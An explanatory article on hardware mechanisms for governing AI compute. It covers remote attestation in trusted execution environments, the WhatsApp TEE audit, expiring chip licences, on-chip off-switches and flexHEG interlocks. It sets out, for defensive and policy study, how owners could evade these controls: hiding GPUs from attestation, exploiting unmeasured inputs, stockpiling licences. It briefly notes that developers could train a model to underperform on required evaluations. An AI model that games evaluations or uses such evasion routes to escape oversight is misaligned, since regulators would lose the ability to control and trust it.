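# Hardware enforcement layers for AI governance: can secure hardware keep AI systems under external control?

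## What is a hardware enforcement layer, and what is it meant to control?

A hardware enforcement layer is a set of functions in or around an AI chip that lets an outside party monitor the chip, verify claims about how its owner uses it, or restrict what it can do. The outside party might be a regulator, a rival government, an international body, or the company whose model runs on the chip. Other names for roughly the same idea include "on-chip governance" and "hardware-enabled mechanisms". Some of the components already ship in commercial chips, but the versions that could hold a government to a treaty exist mostly as designs.

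Hardware enforcement relies on the fact that developers train and run the most capable ("frontier") AI systems in data centres on thousands of accelerators, processors such as Nvidia's H100 that do the arithmetic of neural networks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one frontier developer that uses more than 100,000 H100s. Chips are easier to control than data and algorithms, which anyone can copy across a border in seconds, because chips are physical objects and very few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia dominates design, TSMC dominates fabrication, and ASML is a leading supplier of the machines that fabrication needs. High-end AI chips for data centres were also less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them would affect few other chips.

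### Why put a rule in hardware

A computer is a stack of layers. From the bottom up, they are the silicon; the firmware, which is the low-level software that starts and manages the chip; the operating system; and applications, including the programs that train AI models. Whoever controls one layer can usually override the layers above it. A user who controls the operating system can delete a rule written into an application, but will find it much harder to remove a rule from the firmware if the silicon loads only firmware that the chip's maker has approved.

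That approval relies on three pieces of cryptography. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. Any change to the data changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find other data with the same one. A key pair is two linked numbers, a private key that the holder keeps secret and a public key that the holder publishes. The holder uses the private key to compute a digital signature from a message, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

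Companies already use hardware enforcement. On-chip functions in the iPhone block unauthorised applications, and Google uses similar functions to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Both examples come from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Nvidia once used signed firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards.

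It is harder to tell what a computation is for from low in the stack. A chip training a language model and a chip simulating the climate both do large amounts of arithmetic. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, found no straightforward way for firmware to tell the two apart, and concluded that until someone finds one, some fraction of chips would have to stay exempt from monitoring.

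### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) is the most systematic inventory of proposals so far. It sorts 20 mechanisms by function. Monitoring detects how people are using computing power, for example by metering a building's electricity. Verification lets a chip's owner prove a claim to someone who does not trust the owner. One method is remote attestation, a signed report of what a chip has loaded. Enforcement constrains the owner, for instance by making a chip slow down or stop without a valid licence.

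Unlike enforcement, verification needs the owner's cooperation. CNAS therefore paired the two, with the licence as the remedy when an owner refuses a legally required verification.

Ansari also rated each mechanism on a four-point scale adapted from the nine "technology readiness levels" that engineers use to describe how mature a technology is.

| Rating | Readiness level | Examples |
|---|---|---|
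| Currently deployable | 7–9: working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, site inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | 4–6: engineering remains, but no basic research | Location checks in software, chip registries, attestation with today's commercial chips |
| Requires R&D | 2–3: plausible, without a working prototype | Counting operations on the chip, hardware off-switches, attestation that can withstand a state |
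| Speculative | 1: a concept without a clear route to a product | Training runs that start only when several governments sign |

Nothing in the top row depends on a security function inside the chip. The mechanisms governments could use now are administrative or sit outside the processor, and those a treaty would need most are largely in the third row. Ansari alone rated the mechanisms, based on the published literature and without a panel of experts, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Classified work may be further along.

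### Who would control whom

"External control" can describe at least four different relations, and a design that suits one may be useless or offensive in another.

The most familiar kind of control is a state's control over a company. A government might require developers to report large training runs, or forbid the sale of advanced chips to certain buyers. Such export controls are hard to target well, according to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), and smugglers evade them. Courts in the exporting country can't reach whoever ends up with a smuggled chip, which is why a restriction built into the chip itself is appealing.

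There is no court to enforce rules between states. Shavit cites the START arms treaties as a precedent, under which Russia let American inspectors make random checks of its missiles in return for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits. For AI, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that it is extremely difficult to find or create an institution that all the major powers would trust with inspection and enforcement, and proposed that a device fill the role. Its users could configure it to let either the chip's owner alone or a quorum of states set the rules.

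A developer may also want control over a customer who physically holds its model. If the developer encrypts the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) so that only particular chips can decrypt them, the customer can run the model privately but cannot copy it or remove its safeguards. In November 2023, researchers at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, and the startup Mithril Security built a small demonstration of this, publicised by CNAS (2024), in which the security module of an Intel processor restricted unauthorised use of a model. The developer is the controlling party here, whereas in the two relations above it is one of the parties under control.

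The last purpose is to keep the AI system itself under human control. Petrie and colleagues counted loss of control among the most severe risks of advanced AI, and suggested that states could use the hardware to cap the computation used in a training run, or to halt training when a model scores too high on a test of dangerous capabilities. These measures affect the system only by restricting the people who train it, and only before it is finished.

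### How capable an opponent

Whether a layer is secure depends on who is trying to defeat it. Ansari distinguished three tiers of adversary. Commercial actors who want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties would mostly look for flaws in firmware and software, and existing defences can in principle handle these attacks. Well-resourced groups outside government could also physically attack selected chips with commercially available equipment. States have laboratories that can take a chip apart and alter its circuits, but this work is slow and must be done one chip at a time. Ansari therefore thought the greater danger from a state was a back door inserted during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip in a production run.

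Adversaries differ in whether they care about being caught, as well as in their resources. CNAS distinguished minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and Shavit assumed a covert opponent, one who breaks the rules only if it can still appear to comply. Ansari's recommended standard for states rests on a similar assumption. It requires tamper-evident hardware, which shows that someone has interfered with it, but not tamper-proof hardware, which would resist the interference or disable itself. This seems right for a treaty member that admits inspectors, but a smuggler who will never be inspected has no reason to mind leaving evidence.

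An adversary's position also matters. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a follow-up on the use of finished models, combines the three tiers with four roles an adversary might have: the model's developer, the company that deploys it, the end user, and anyone who retrains or builds on it. Fifteen of the paper's 20 mechanisms had commercial technology behind them, but none was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

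### From trusted computing to flexHEG

The technology is older than its use in AI policy. In the early 2000s Microsoft, Intel, IBM, HP and AMD formed the Trusted Computing Group to promote a standard for more secure PCs. Its main product was the Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip that holds a secret key from the factory and records hashes of the software that a computer loads as it starts. The module, which Windows 11 now requires, lets a remote party check what the machine is running.

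Critics objected that the design secured the machine against its own owner. In *Can you trust your computer?*, the free-software campaigner Stallman (2002) asked, "Who should your computer take its orders from?" and argued that media and technology companies were planning to take the owner's place. *‘Trusted Computing’ Frequently Asked Questions*, by the security engineer Ross Anderson (2003), made the related point that the new machines are more trustworthy from the point of view of software companies. Some critics proposed an "owner override", which would let a person sitting at the machine choose what it reported. The group's members refused because nobody else could then believe the reports. The critics' objection is hard to resolve because the members were right about the engineering. A chip is no use to an outside party if its owner can falsify its reports.

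Proposals for AI chips deliberately adopt this property but narrow it. Shavit excluded personal computers on ethical grounds, and CNAS wanted the mechanisms mainly on data-centre chips, with no secret monitoring. These limits address much of the worry about individual liberty. They do less for a country that buys its chips from a rival's industry, which is in roughly the same position as Stallman's PC owner.

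Shavit's 2023 proposal was an early detailed design for AI. Firmware would save a copy of the model's weights at random moments and keep a hash of it. The developer would store a transcript of the training run, and inspectors would test whether that transcript could have produced the saved weights. Governments would track chips from the factory so that nobody could train on a hidden stock. Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the chips. If a fraction *q* of an owner's chips hold incriminating evidence, the probability that *s* randomly chosen chips all miss it is about (1 − *q*)^*s*, which shrinks quickly as *s* grows. For a training run of about 10^25 operations and an owner with 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculated that 771 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. Covering ten million faster chips worldwide would take about 232 inspectors,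 compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

The scheme includes physical visits because Shavit did not expect the defences to hold against a well-resourced owner with unlimited access to the chip. Shavit also noted in a footnote that the chip's maker, who writes and signs the firmware, might collude with the owner.

Two American reports on export controls followed in January 2024. CNAS proposed a hardened security module that would block a chip if it lacked current firmware or a required licence, and estimated that leading firms could develop the module in 18 months to four years. The RAND Corporation's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Kulp and colleagues, examined licences that expire and limits on how many chips can work together at high speed.

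The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, based on an idea by David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It would enclose the AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors the chip's traffic. An August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), called for "no technically viable means to bypass the check" and for rules that governments could change without new hardware. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) described the proposal at greater length that month in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. A three-part study followed in April 2025. By then the researchers had widened the concept to include claims that owners choose to verify. They now thought the original vision of fully automatic compliance checks was unlikely to be feasible, partly because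 states would see it as a violation of sovereignty.

FlexHEG's second processor could block the chip unless its owner installed an update every few months, and an update could bring new rules. In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, the GNU Project's web version of his essay, Stallman complains that suppliers can change the deal in this way once people depend on the product. Supporters of flexHEG regard the same power as a safeguard against outdated regulation. Which description fits depends on who controls the updates, so Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, treated international trust in the devices as a problem that engineering alone would not solve.

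The 2024 memo expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Ansari reported that nobody had yet fabricated a flexHEG or tested one against physical attack.

Whether secure hardware can keep AI under external control depends on four questions. Does the mechanism work, so that its reports are accurate and its restrictions take effect? Can it withstand tampering by an owner who has the chip in a laboratory? Can outsiders trust the company that designed it and holds its signing keys? Who has the authority to set the rules and change them later? A good answer to one does little to settle the others. Two common demands, that the hardware be non-proprietary and that it fit international frameworks, mainly concern the third and fourth questions and do little to prevent physical tampering.

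## How does a chip prove what it is running?

The best-developed way to get a trustworthy report of what a chip is running is a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated, encrypted area of a processor that is meant to be closed even to the machine's operator. Chip companies sell TEEs as "confidential computing", mainly to customers who rent machines in someone else's data centre and want assurance that the operator cannot read their data and that the machine is running the software they sent. A regulator or treaty inspector mostly cares about which software is running, and can use the same hardware to check. A purely mathematical alternative is a zero-knowledge proof that a particular model produced a particular output, but *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) puts the slowdown at several orders of magnitude.

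### From a secret key to a measurement

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) documents a working TEE in unusual detail. Meta built the system on AMD server processors, so AMD's design is a convenient example.

The proof starts with a secret number, unique to each chip, that AMD burns into the silicon where ordinary software cannot read it. A small security processor inside the main one derives a signing key from this secret and the version numbers of the chip's firmware, so the key changes when the firmware is updated. If an operator reinstalls an old version with a known flaw, the chip returns to that version's key, and AMD's certificate for the key identifies the version.

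The next step is secure boot. When a machine powers on, it first runs a short program from read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture. That program checks the signature on the next piece of firmware and halts if the signature is wrong. Each piece then checks the one after it in the same way, up to the operating system. Nvidia's GPUs have their own version of secure boot, which loads only firmware signed by Nvidia.

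Secure boot limits what can run, but it leaves nothing for a distant party to look at. That is the job of measurement. The hardware hashes each component before running it and folds the hash into a register that software can add to but cannot set to a value of its choosing. If *M* is the register's value, *x* is the next component and *H* is the hash function, the update is

*M*(new) = *H*( *M*(old) ‖ *H*(*x*) )

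where ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The final value depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded. A verifier with a list of approved components can compute the value they should produce and compare it with the one in the register.

AMD's security processor starts with a single large measurement of a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that can share one physical server with many others. Just before the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes its firmware, its kernel (the core of the operating system), its start-up options and a small start-up file system. The measurement covers later software indirectly, because the start-up file system contains the expected hash of the main file system, which contains the program that checks the application. A change to any of this software should therefore make a check fail.

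The processor also isolates the virtual machine, since none of this would help if the operator could alter the software once it was running. The processor encrypts everything it writes to the memory chips, using a different key for each virtual machine, and the keys never leave the processor in readable form. The encryption also depends on the physical address, so the operator cannot usefully move an encrypted block to another address. Further checks stop the hypervisor, the software that creates and manages virtual machines, from swapping or remapping pages of memory. The hypervisor can still see which addresses the virtual machine uses and switch the machine off.

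### One attestation from request to acceptance

WhatsApp offers AI features such as summaries of unread messages. The models are too large for a phone, so they run on servers that belong to Meta, which is not supposed to be able to read the messages. Before a phone sends any text, it goes through a remote attestation:

1. The phone opens a connection and includes a nonce, a random number that it has just generated.
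2. A program inside the virtual machine, the attestation agent, creates a new key pair for this connection. It assembles a bundle containing the nonce, AMD's certificates for the chip, and proofs that the software appears in a log kept by an outside company, currently Cloudflare.
3. The agent hands hashes of the new public key and of the bundle to AMD's security processor. The security processor puts them in a report along with the launch measurement and the firmware versions, and signs the report with the chip's own key.
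4. The agent sends everything back to the phone.
5. The phone checks the signature on the report and then the chain of certificates behind it. AMD's root key vouches for an intermediate key, which vouches for the chip's key. The WhatsApp app has the root key built in.
6. The phone checks that the nonce is its own, that the public key in the report is the one securing the connection, that the log lists the software and nobody has revoked it, and that the firmware is no older than the app allows.
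7. If every check passes, the phone sends the message.

Each check blocks a different kind of cheating. Without the nonce, an attacker could replay an old report. Without the match between public keys, a genuine TEE could supply the report while another machine received the messages. Without the certificate chain, the phone could verify only that somebody's key had signed a hash. The chain ends at AMD's root key, so anyone who controlled that key could certify a chip that does not exist.

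An inspector could follow the same steps as the phone. Gloria Z suggested that a company could let a treaty auditor request attestations from all of its deployments without seeing any user's data. A developer who encrypts its model's weights can also use attestation to decide which machines get the decryption key. This doesn't give anyone control over a developer training its own model, because that developer already has everything the run requires.

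### Enclaves, virtual machines and GPUs

The main commercial designs differ in how much software they put inside the protected area.

| Design | What it isolates | What must be sound inside it | Main limit for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | One application | That application | Early versions had little memory and needed purpose-built software |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | An operating system and its applications | Protects the CPU side only |
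| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | An operating system and its applications | Protects the CPU side only |
| Nvidia's confidential mode | One or more GPUs assigned to a virtual machine | Nvidia's firmware, plus the driver in the virtual machine | Needs a CPU with its own TEE |

SGX gives an auditor the least code to read, but it suits small programs, such as ones that manage keys. TDX and SEV-SNP let a company move existing software into a TEE more or less unchanged. However, their trusted computing base is much larger because it includes the guest operating system, so a flaw there can undo the protection.

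None of the CPU designs covers the GPU, where nearly all of a model's arithmetic happens. Nvidia added a confidential mode with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2023), a company white paper updated in August 2025, describes how it works. The GPU has its own fused key and secure boot, and produces its own signed report. The driver in the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on a shared key and encrypt the data they exchange. The GPU does not encrypt its own main memory, which sits in the same package as the processor.

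The white paper also requires a CPU with TDX or AMD's equivalent, both to protect data on its way to the GPU and to show what the GPU is working on. A GPU's report shows that the chip is a genuine Nvidia product, in confidential mode, with approved firmware, but it does not show what the chip is being used for. The CPU sends the GPU every command, so the verifier has to look at the CPU's measurement of the program giving those commands.

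In WhatsApp's system, the virtual machine fetches the GPU's report as it starts, compares it with reference values that Nvidia publishes, and shuts down if they don't match. The phone can reasonably rely on this check because it has verified the virtual machine's code. Other systems check the evidence from both chips together. One is *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source prototype on Intel TDX and the H100, which reuses a recent attestation for a while to reduce the overhead to a few milliseconds per request. In both designs, the verifier depends on two vendors, and a serious flaw at either one makes the combined report worthless.

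SEV-SNP and TDX both provide attestation mainly on the CPU side, and Nvidia's mode works with either. Ansari considered SEV-SNP less relevant to frontier AI than TDX because of its CPU-side attestation, but that reason applies equally to TDX.

### How many GPUs at once

Frontier models need many GPUs working together, and the literature on AI governance has often treated this as the main obstacle to using TEEs. In April 2026, Ansari repeated a statement by Petrie and colleagues, by then out of date, that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support multi-GPU workloads, and concluded that it was better suited to small tasks on single chips.

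Nvidia released a mode for eight-GPU Hopper servers in April 2025. According to Nvidia's announcement, attestation in this mode covers the GPUs and the four switches that connect them, but the links between them carry unencrypted data. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts those links, though Nvidia's release notes from August 2025 still list the B200 for use one GPU at a time. By July 2026, Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* listed eight GPUs with encrypted links as the supported maximum on Blackwell servers. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, independently confirmed that groups of GPUs on a B300 server work inside a confidential virtual machine. Nvidia describes its current-generation Vera Rubin NVL72 rack as a single protected domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

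So the old objection no longer holds for running a model, since one server or rack is often enough. It still partly applies to training. A developer with 100,000 GPUs has 12,500 eight-GPU servers, or about 1,400 racks of 72, each of which would attest separately. The auditor would have to establish that the reports belong to one training run and that the network joining the machines connects to nothing else. Yin and Wang also found that attestation of the fabric, the links and switches between the GPUs, still has a gap even within a single server.

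### What it costs in speed

Confidential mode barely slows arithmetic. On a B300, Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication at 99.8% of its normal speed. The slowdown comes from traffic between the CPU and the GPU. Normally a GPU fetches data directly from the CPU's memory. In confidential mode it can't, so the system encrypts each transfer and copies it to a shared staging area, called a bounce buffer, where the GPU collects it.

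How much this matters depends heavily on who is measuring and what they measure. The most detailed figures are in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* by Verma and Drean (2026), who work at Tinfoil, a company that sells confidential AI services.

| Measured by | Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Running a large Qwen model on B300s with tuned software | 1.0–7.5% less throughput |
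| Yin and Wang | Running language models on two Blackwell platforms | 13–27% less throughput |
| Verma and Drean | Running models with software tuned for confidential mode | As little as about 1% more delay per token |
| Verma and Drean | Running models with untuned software | About 30% to over 100% more delay per token |
| Verma and Drean | Fine-tuning on eight H200s or B300s | 18–32% less throughput |

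Differences in software explain part of the gap between these figures. Verma and Drean found that starting one operation on a B300 took 26 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 7.4 normally, and that a single step of a model can involve hundreds or thousands of such starts. Software can bundle these into one command. It can also keep the program that schedules the work from having to wait for each new token to return through the bounce buffer. Nvidia's test used software with both fixes, so its low figures are believable for well-tuned systems. A company that only switches the mode on should expect a larger slowdown, even though the mode is marketed as needing no code changes.

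Some slowdowns occur only occasionally. Yin and Wang found that loading a model took 34 times as long, which hardly matters for a service that runs one model for weeks but would matter for one that often swaps models. Newer hardware can encrypt the link directly, without the bounce buffer, but the CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must all support this. Verma and Drean were still waiting for Linux kernel support in June 2026.

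The training figures are the most relevant to limits on frontier AI, but they have the least evidence behind them. They come from one run per setting, on single servers, and from fine-tuning (adjusting a finished model), whereas the rules under discussion mostly concern training from scratch on thousands of chips. A developer who lost 20% of its throughput would need 25% more chips to finish on the same schedule. The loss was smaller when each step involved more arithmetic, so large training runs might lose less, but traffic between servers could increase the loss.

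### Commercial use and the WhatsApp audit

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to run AI features on servers without being able to see users' requests. At first the service used only Apple's own chips and data centres. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced an extension to Google's data centres, using Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors with TDX, and Google's Titan security chip. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), the two companies also built an open-source version of the software that hosts the virtual machines, so that outsiders can inspect it.

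Apple evidently does not think a TEE is enough. It counts the host's firmware and operating system as part of the trusted computing base, although a TEE is supposed to remove the need to trust them. It keeps a tamper-evident ledger of every Google machine in the system. For components that could leak user data if compromised, it bases software attestation on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so that forging a report would take more than one dishonest or careless vendor. This is probably the closest commercial precedent for a device that rivals could share. However, Apple remains the single authority, because its devices accept only software it has approved. It also planned to phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview period.

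WhatsApp's system is more informative about what goes wrong, because Meta had the security firm Trail of Bits audit it before launch and published the results. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them high-severity.

Two of the issues involved inputs that the measurement left out. The first was a file of settings that the virtual machine read after the hardware had taken its measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used this file to load hostile code that logged every message. The second was a set of tables in which the host describes the available hardware to the operating system. A malicious host could have described a fake device and used it to read protected memory. In both cases, the attestation would have passed with a correct hash and signature, because the measurement covered only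 part of what determined the machine's behaviour.

Other findings concerned the client's checks. The app accepted the version number reported by the firmware, when it should have read it from AMD's certificate. The original design also had no nonce, so someone who broke into a TEE once could have impersonated it indefinitely. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, the audit also found that the system initially had no security checks on the Nvidia GPUs and would have accepted a report from any AMD processor of the right type, including one that an attacker had compromised elsewhere.

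Meta resolved 16 of the issues before launch and partly addressed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, all of low or informational severity. It now restricts the settings, checks the hardware tables as the machine starts, and publishes the identities of its authorised processors.

Trail of Bits concluded that the basic model was sound and that these were implementation flaws, which other TEE systems are likely to repeat. This is fairly reassuring for a privacy product, since Meta had invited the auditors and wanted to fix what they found. But under a treaty, the party that designs the software may have something to hide, and it could hide it in an input left out of the measurement. Gloria Z thought such gaps were perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail.

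### What a valid report leaves open

If the measurement is complete and every check passes, the verifier knows that a genuine chip loaded a particular piece of software, but at least three things remain unproven.

A hash identifies a program without showing whether it obeys any rule, so somebody has to read the source code and confirm that it produces exactly the program with that hash. Confirming the match is difficult because compiling the same code twice often gives slightly different results. Some of what runs may also be secret. Meta makes its binaries available to eligible researchers but keeps its models and system prompts private, publishing only their hashes in a public log. An outsider can therefore tell that a model has changed, but not whether the new one is more dangerous. Gloria Z pointed out that a badly specified hashing scheme, such as one that ignores the order of the weights,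 could also give two quite different models the same hash.

Attestation also doesn't prove that the machine is still in the state in which it started, because the measurement describes only the launch. If an attacker later exploits a flaw in the running kernel, they can replace programs or change settings without changing the launch measurement. The nonce doesn't help, since it shows only that the report is new. Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. Designers remove unneeded components to give attackers less to exploit, and Meta regularly restarts its virtual machines, but these measures only reduce the risk.

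The third gap is the most serious for limits on training. Attestation covers one virtual machine, and the operator can start another. Nvidia's mode assigns each GPU to one virtual machine at a time, so a hidden job could not share a GPU with a declared one. But the operator could leave some GPUs out of the declared pool or reassign them between attestations.

Gloria Z gave an example of how little it would take. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations per second, and its operator conceals 1% of the total capacity:

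- The whole data centre performs 10^4 × 10^15 = 10^19 operations per second.
- The hidden 1% performs 10^17 operations per second.
- Reaching 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes 10^24 ÷ 10^17 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

Gloria Z rounded this to about 100 days, assuming that the chips run at full speed. At a more realistic 40% of that speed, the hidden run would take about 290 days. In a data centre ten times the size, 1% of capacity would cross the threshold in 12 days at full speed. To be sure that the original 10,000 GPUs could not secretly perform 10^24 operations in a year, an auditor would have to account for all but about 0.3% of their capacity.

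One remedy is to have each chip count its own operations. Nvidia's GPUs already contain performance counters that could be a starting point, but Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Nvidia disables them in full confidential mode because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. Keeping the workload private therefore removes one of the simplest ways to measure it. Gloria Z wrote that there is no settled design for bounding undeclared computation, and looked mainly to evidence from outside the TEE, such as power and network monitoring and rerunning randomly chosen workloads.

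## How could a chip refuse to run?

Attestation lets a chip's owner prove what one machine is running, but it doesn't stop the owner from running something else on the next machine. Enforcement designs let a chip work only while it has permission. Most are a kind of deadman's switch, which cuts the chip off when permission lapses, so no order to stop is needed. Petrie (2025) explains in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that they work this way because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place.

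### Licences that run out

Offline licensing is the simplest version. A regulator signs a licence for a set amount of computation, the chip counts that amount down, and the owner needs a new licence when it reaches zero. The chip needs no live connection because the licence is a small file that can arrive by any route, including email. O'Gara and colleagues compare the licence to a temporary password. They suggest using offline licensing, for example, on chips exported to countries where theft or illegal resale is likely.

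Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a minimal version that needs only new firmware. Each licence contains the chip's identity number, a serial number of its own, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track hours of use. The example licence allows 10^15 cycles. At about 1.8 billion cycles per second, a typical speed for an H100, that is roughly six and a half days. The chip would go through these steps:

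1. After secure boot, the firmware looks in the chip's permanent memory for a licence.
2. It checks the regulator's signature, using a public key stored in the firmware. It also checks that the identity number is the chip's own and that the serial number is higher than any used before.
3. If the licence passes, the firmware records the serial number, so that the owner can't use the licence twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
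4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and returns to the first step.

In Petrie's version, a chip without a licence does no computation. RAND's version, according to Ansari, would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its performance. Someone with enough of these chips would still have useful computing power. A hundred thousand unlicensed H100s would be equivalent to 1,000 licensed ones, which could perform just over 10^25 operations in a year at 40% of full speed. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk.

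Petrie listed several ways the firmware scheme could fail. The record of used licences must be stored in memory that the owner can't rewrite. The safest place is a set of eFuses, tiny links that a chip can change only once, but an existing chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip has 100 spare fuses and uses one per licence, each licence must last about 18 days to cover a five-year life. Owners could also stockpile licences and keep running after the regulator stopped issuing them, so Petrie suggested that regulators demand attested proof that an owner has used the old ones. Tampering with the meter is hard to prevent in general. If the maker ever signs flawed firmware, a chip that never receives the fix will keep accepting the flawed version.

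The firmware scheme's main attraction is that it could work on chips customers already own. Based on Nvidia's public documentation, the H100 appears to have the necessary security features. But only the chip's maker can sign the update, and the owner has to install it. Petrie suggested that governments could require the update by law or make it a condition of buying more chips. Neither measure would affect smuggled chips, which would keep running the old firmware. The scheme therefore works best when the firmware is installed at the factory.

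Intel has sold something similar through its On Demand programme, which charged customers to switch on features that were built into some of its server processors but disabled. Customers could buy one-time licences or pay per use. Licences applied to individual processors, and Lenovo's *Enable Intel On Demand* shows an administrator reading out each processor's identification number before uploading an activation key. RAND cited On Demand as a commercial precedent, but Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel archived the supporting software in November 2025 and appears to have abandoned the programme. Customers had complained about paying twice for circuits they already owned.

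On Demand shows that signed licences for individual chips are ordinary engineering, but it is much weaker evidence that they would withstand a determined owner. The owner of an AI chip would have a much stronger reason to break the lock, because an unlicensed AI chip would be nearly worthless, whereas an unlicensed Xeon was still a good processor.

### Off-switches inside the circuit

In the firmware scheme, an attacker who defeats a single check unlocks the whole chip. Petrie's later design spreads the check across thousands of small "security blocks". Each block controls a simple but essential part of the chip, such as a circuit that adds numbers or one that routes data left or right.

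A block's allowance starts at zero whenever the power comes on. The block generates a nonce, which the chip's owner passes to whoever authorises use of the chip. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce and sends it back. If the signature is valid, the block raises its allowance, then subtracts one for every operation it performs. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip, and the wider computation goes wrong.

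Each licence works with only one nonce, so the block doesn't have to store old licences. The nonces are 128 bits long, so repeats are not a practical concern. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each received two licences per block per day for five years, they would use about 3.65 × 10^13 nonces, and the chance that a new nonce matched any of them would be about 10^−25.

The design adds very little to the chip. A compact circuit for checking signatures has about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate that is 36,000 transistors, and Petrie rounded the whole block up to 40,000. The total for an H100 is then:

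- 10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 4 × 10^8 transistors
- 4 × 10^8 ÷ 8 × 10^10 transistors in an H100 = 0.005, or 0.5%

This is a share of the chip's transistors, which Petrie used to estimate the share of its area. Petrie acknowledged that adding thousands of blocks could complicate the chip's physical layout.

In most computer security, the attacker has the advantage, because the defender has to stop every attack and the attacker needs only one success. Petrie argued that this design gives the defender the advantage, because an attacker would have to defeat thousands of separate blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The argument holds for attacks that someone has to repeat on each block, but not for weaknesses that the blocks share. If they all contain the same design error or accept the same signing key, an attacker who finds the error or steals the key can unlock all of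 them. As a remedy, Petrie proposed mixing several designs on each chip, including one that uses no cryptography, and using different keys for different batches of chips. Someone would also have to audit the layout, in case an owner could arrange a workload to use only the parts of the chip that no block controls.

The switch could also cause problems for honest owners. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, all the chips would stop permanently. A break in communications would stop them when their allowances ran out. To reduce these risks, Petrie suggested keeping backup keys in several places and issuing licences that last for days. Operators of isolated data centres may also object to sending out nonces, because random-looking numbers could hide stolen data. Petrie put the batch of nonces at about 10 kilobytes per chip, although 10,000 blocks with 16-byte nonces would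 produce 160 kilobytes.

### A second processor on the data path

The licences described so far control only whether a chip can be used, so a licensed owner could train any model. FlexHEG is an attempt to control what the chip is used for. It would place a second processor, called the guarantee processor, between the AI chip and the outside world. This processor could read data and instructions going in both directions and block any that broke a rule.

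Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call a component in this position an interlock. Because everything reaching the AI chip would have to pass through the interlock, the guarantee processor would not have to rely on what the chip reports about its own work. The processor could also encrypt everything that leaves the device's tamper-proof case and control the keys, so that the chip could exchange data only with approved partners.

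Petrie and colleagues describe many rules that such a device could apply. Four of them show how the difficulty varies.

| Rule | What the guarantee processor would have to know | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on the computation used to train a model | How many operations every contributing chip performed | Developers could bring in the results of earlier runs as "data" |
| Required evaluations during training | That the developer ran the test properly, and the score | Developers could train a model to underperform |
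| Only permitted types of model or training method | What a long series of operations amounts to | Developers could disguise one workload as another |
| A maximum number of connected chips | Which chips exchange data | Developers could train over slow links between groups |

The compute cap has the most detailed design. Each interlock would keep a table of every chip whose work had influenced its own data, with the number of operations each had performed. It would attach the table to any data it sent, and the receiving interlock would keep the higher figure for each chip. Keeping a separate entry for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. A table covering a million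 chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange in training.

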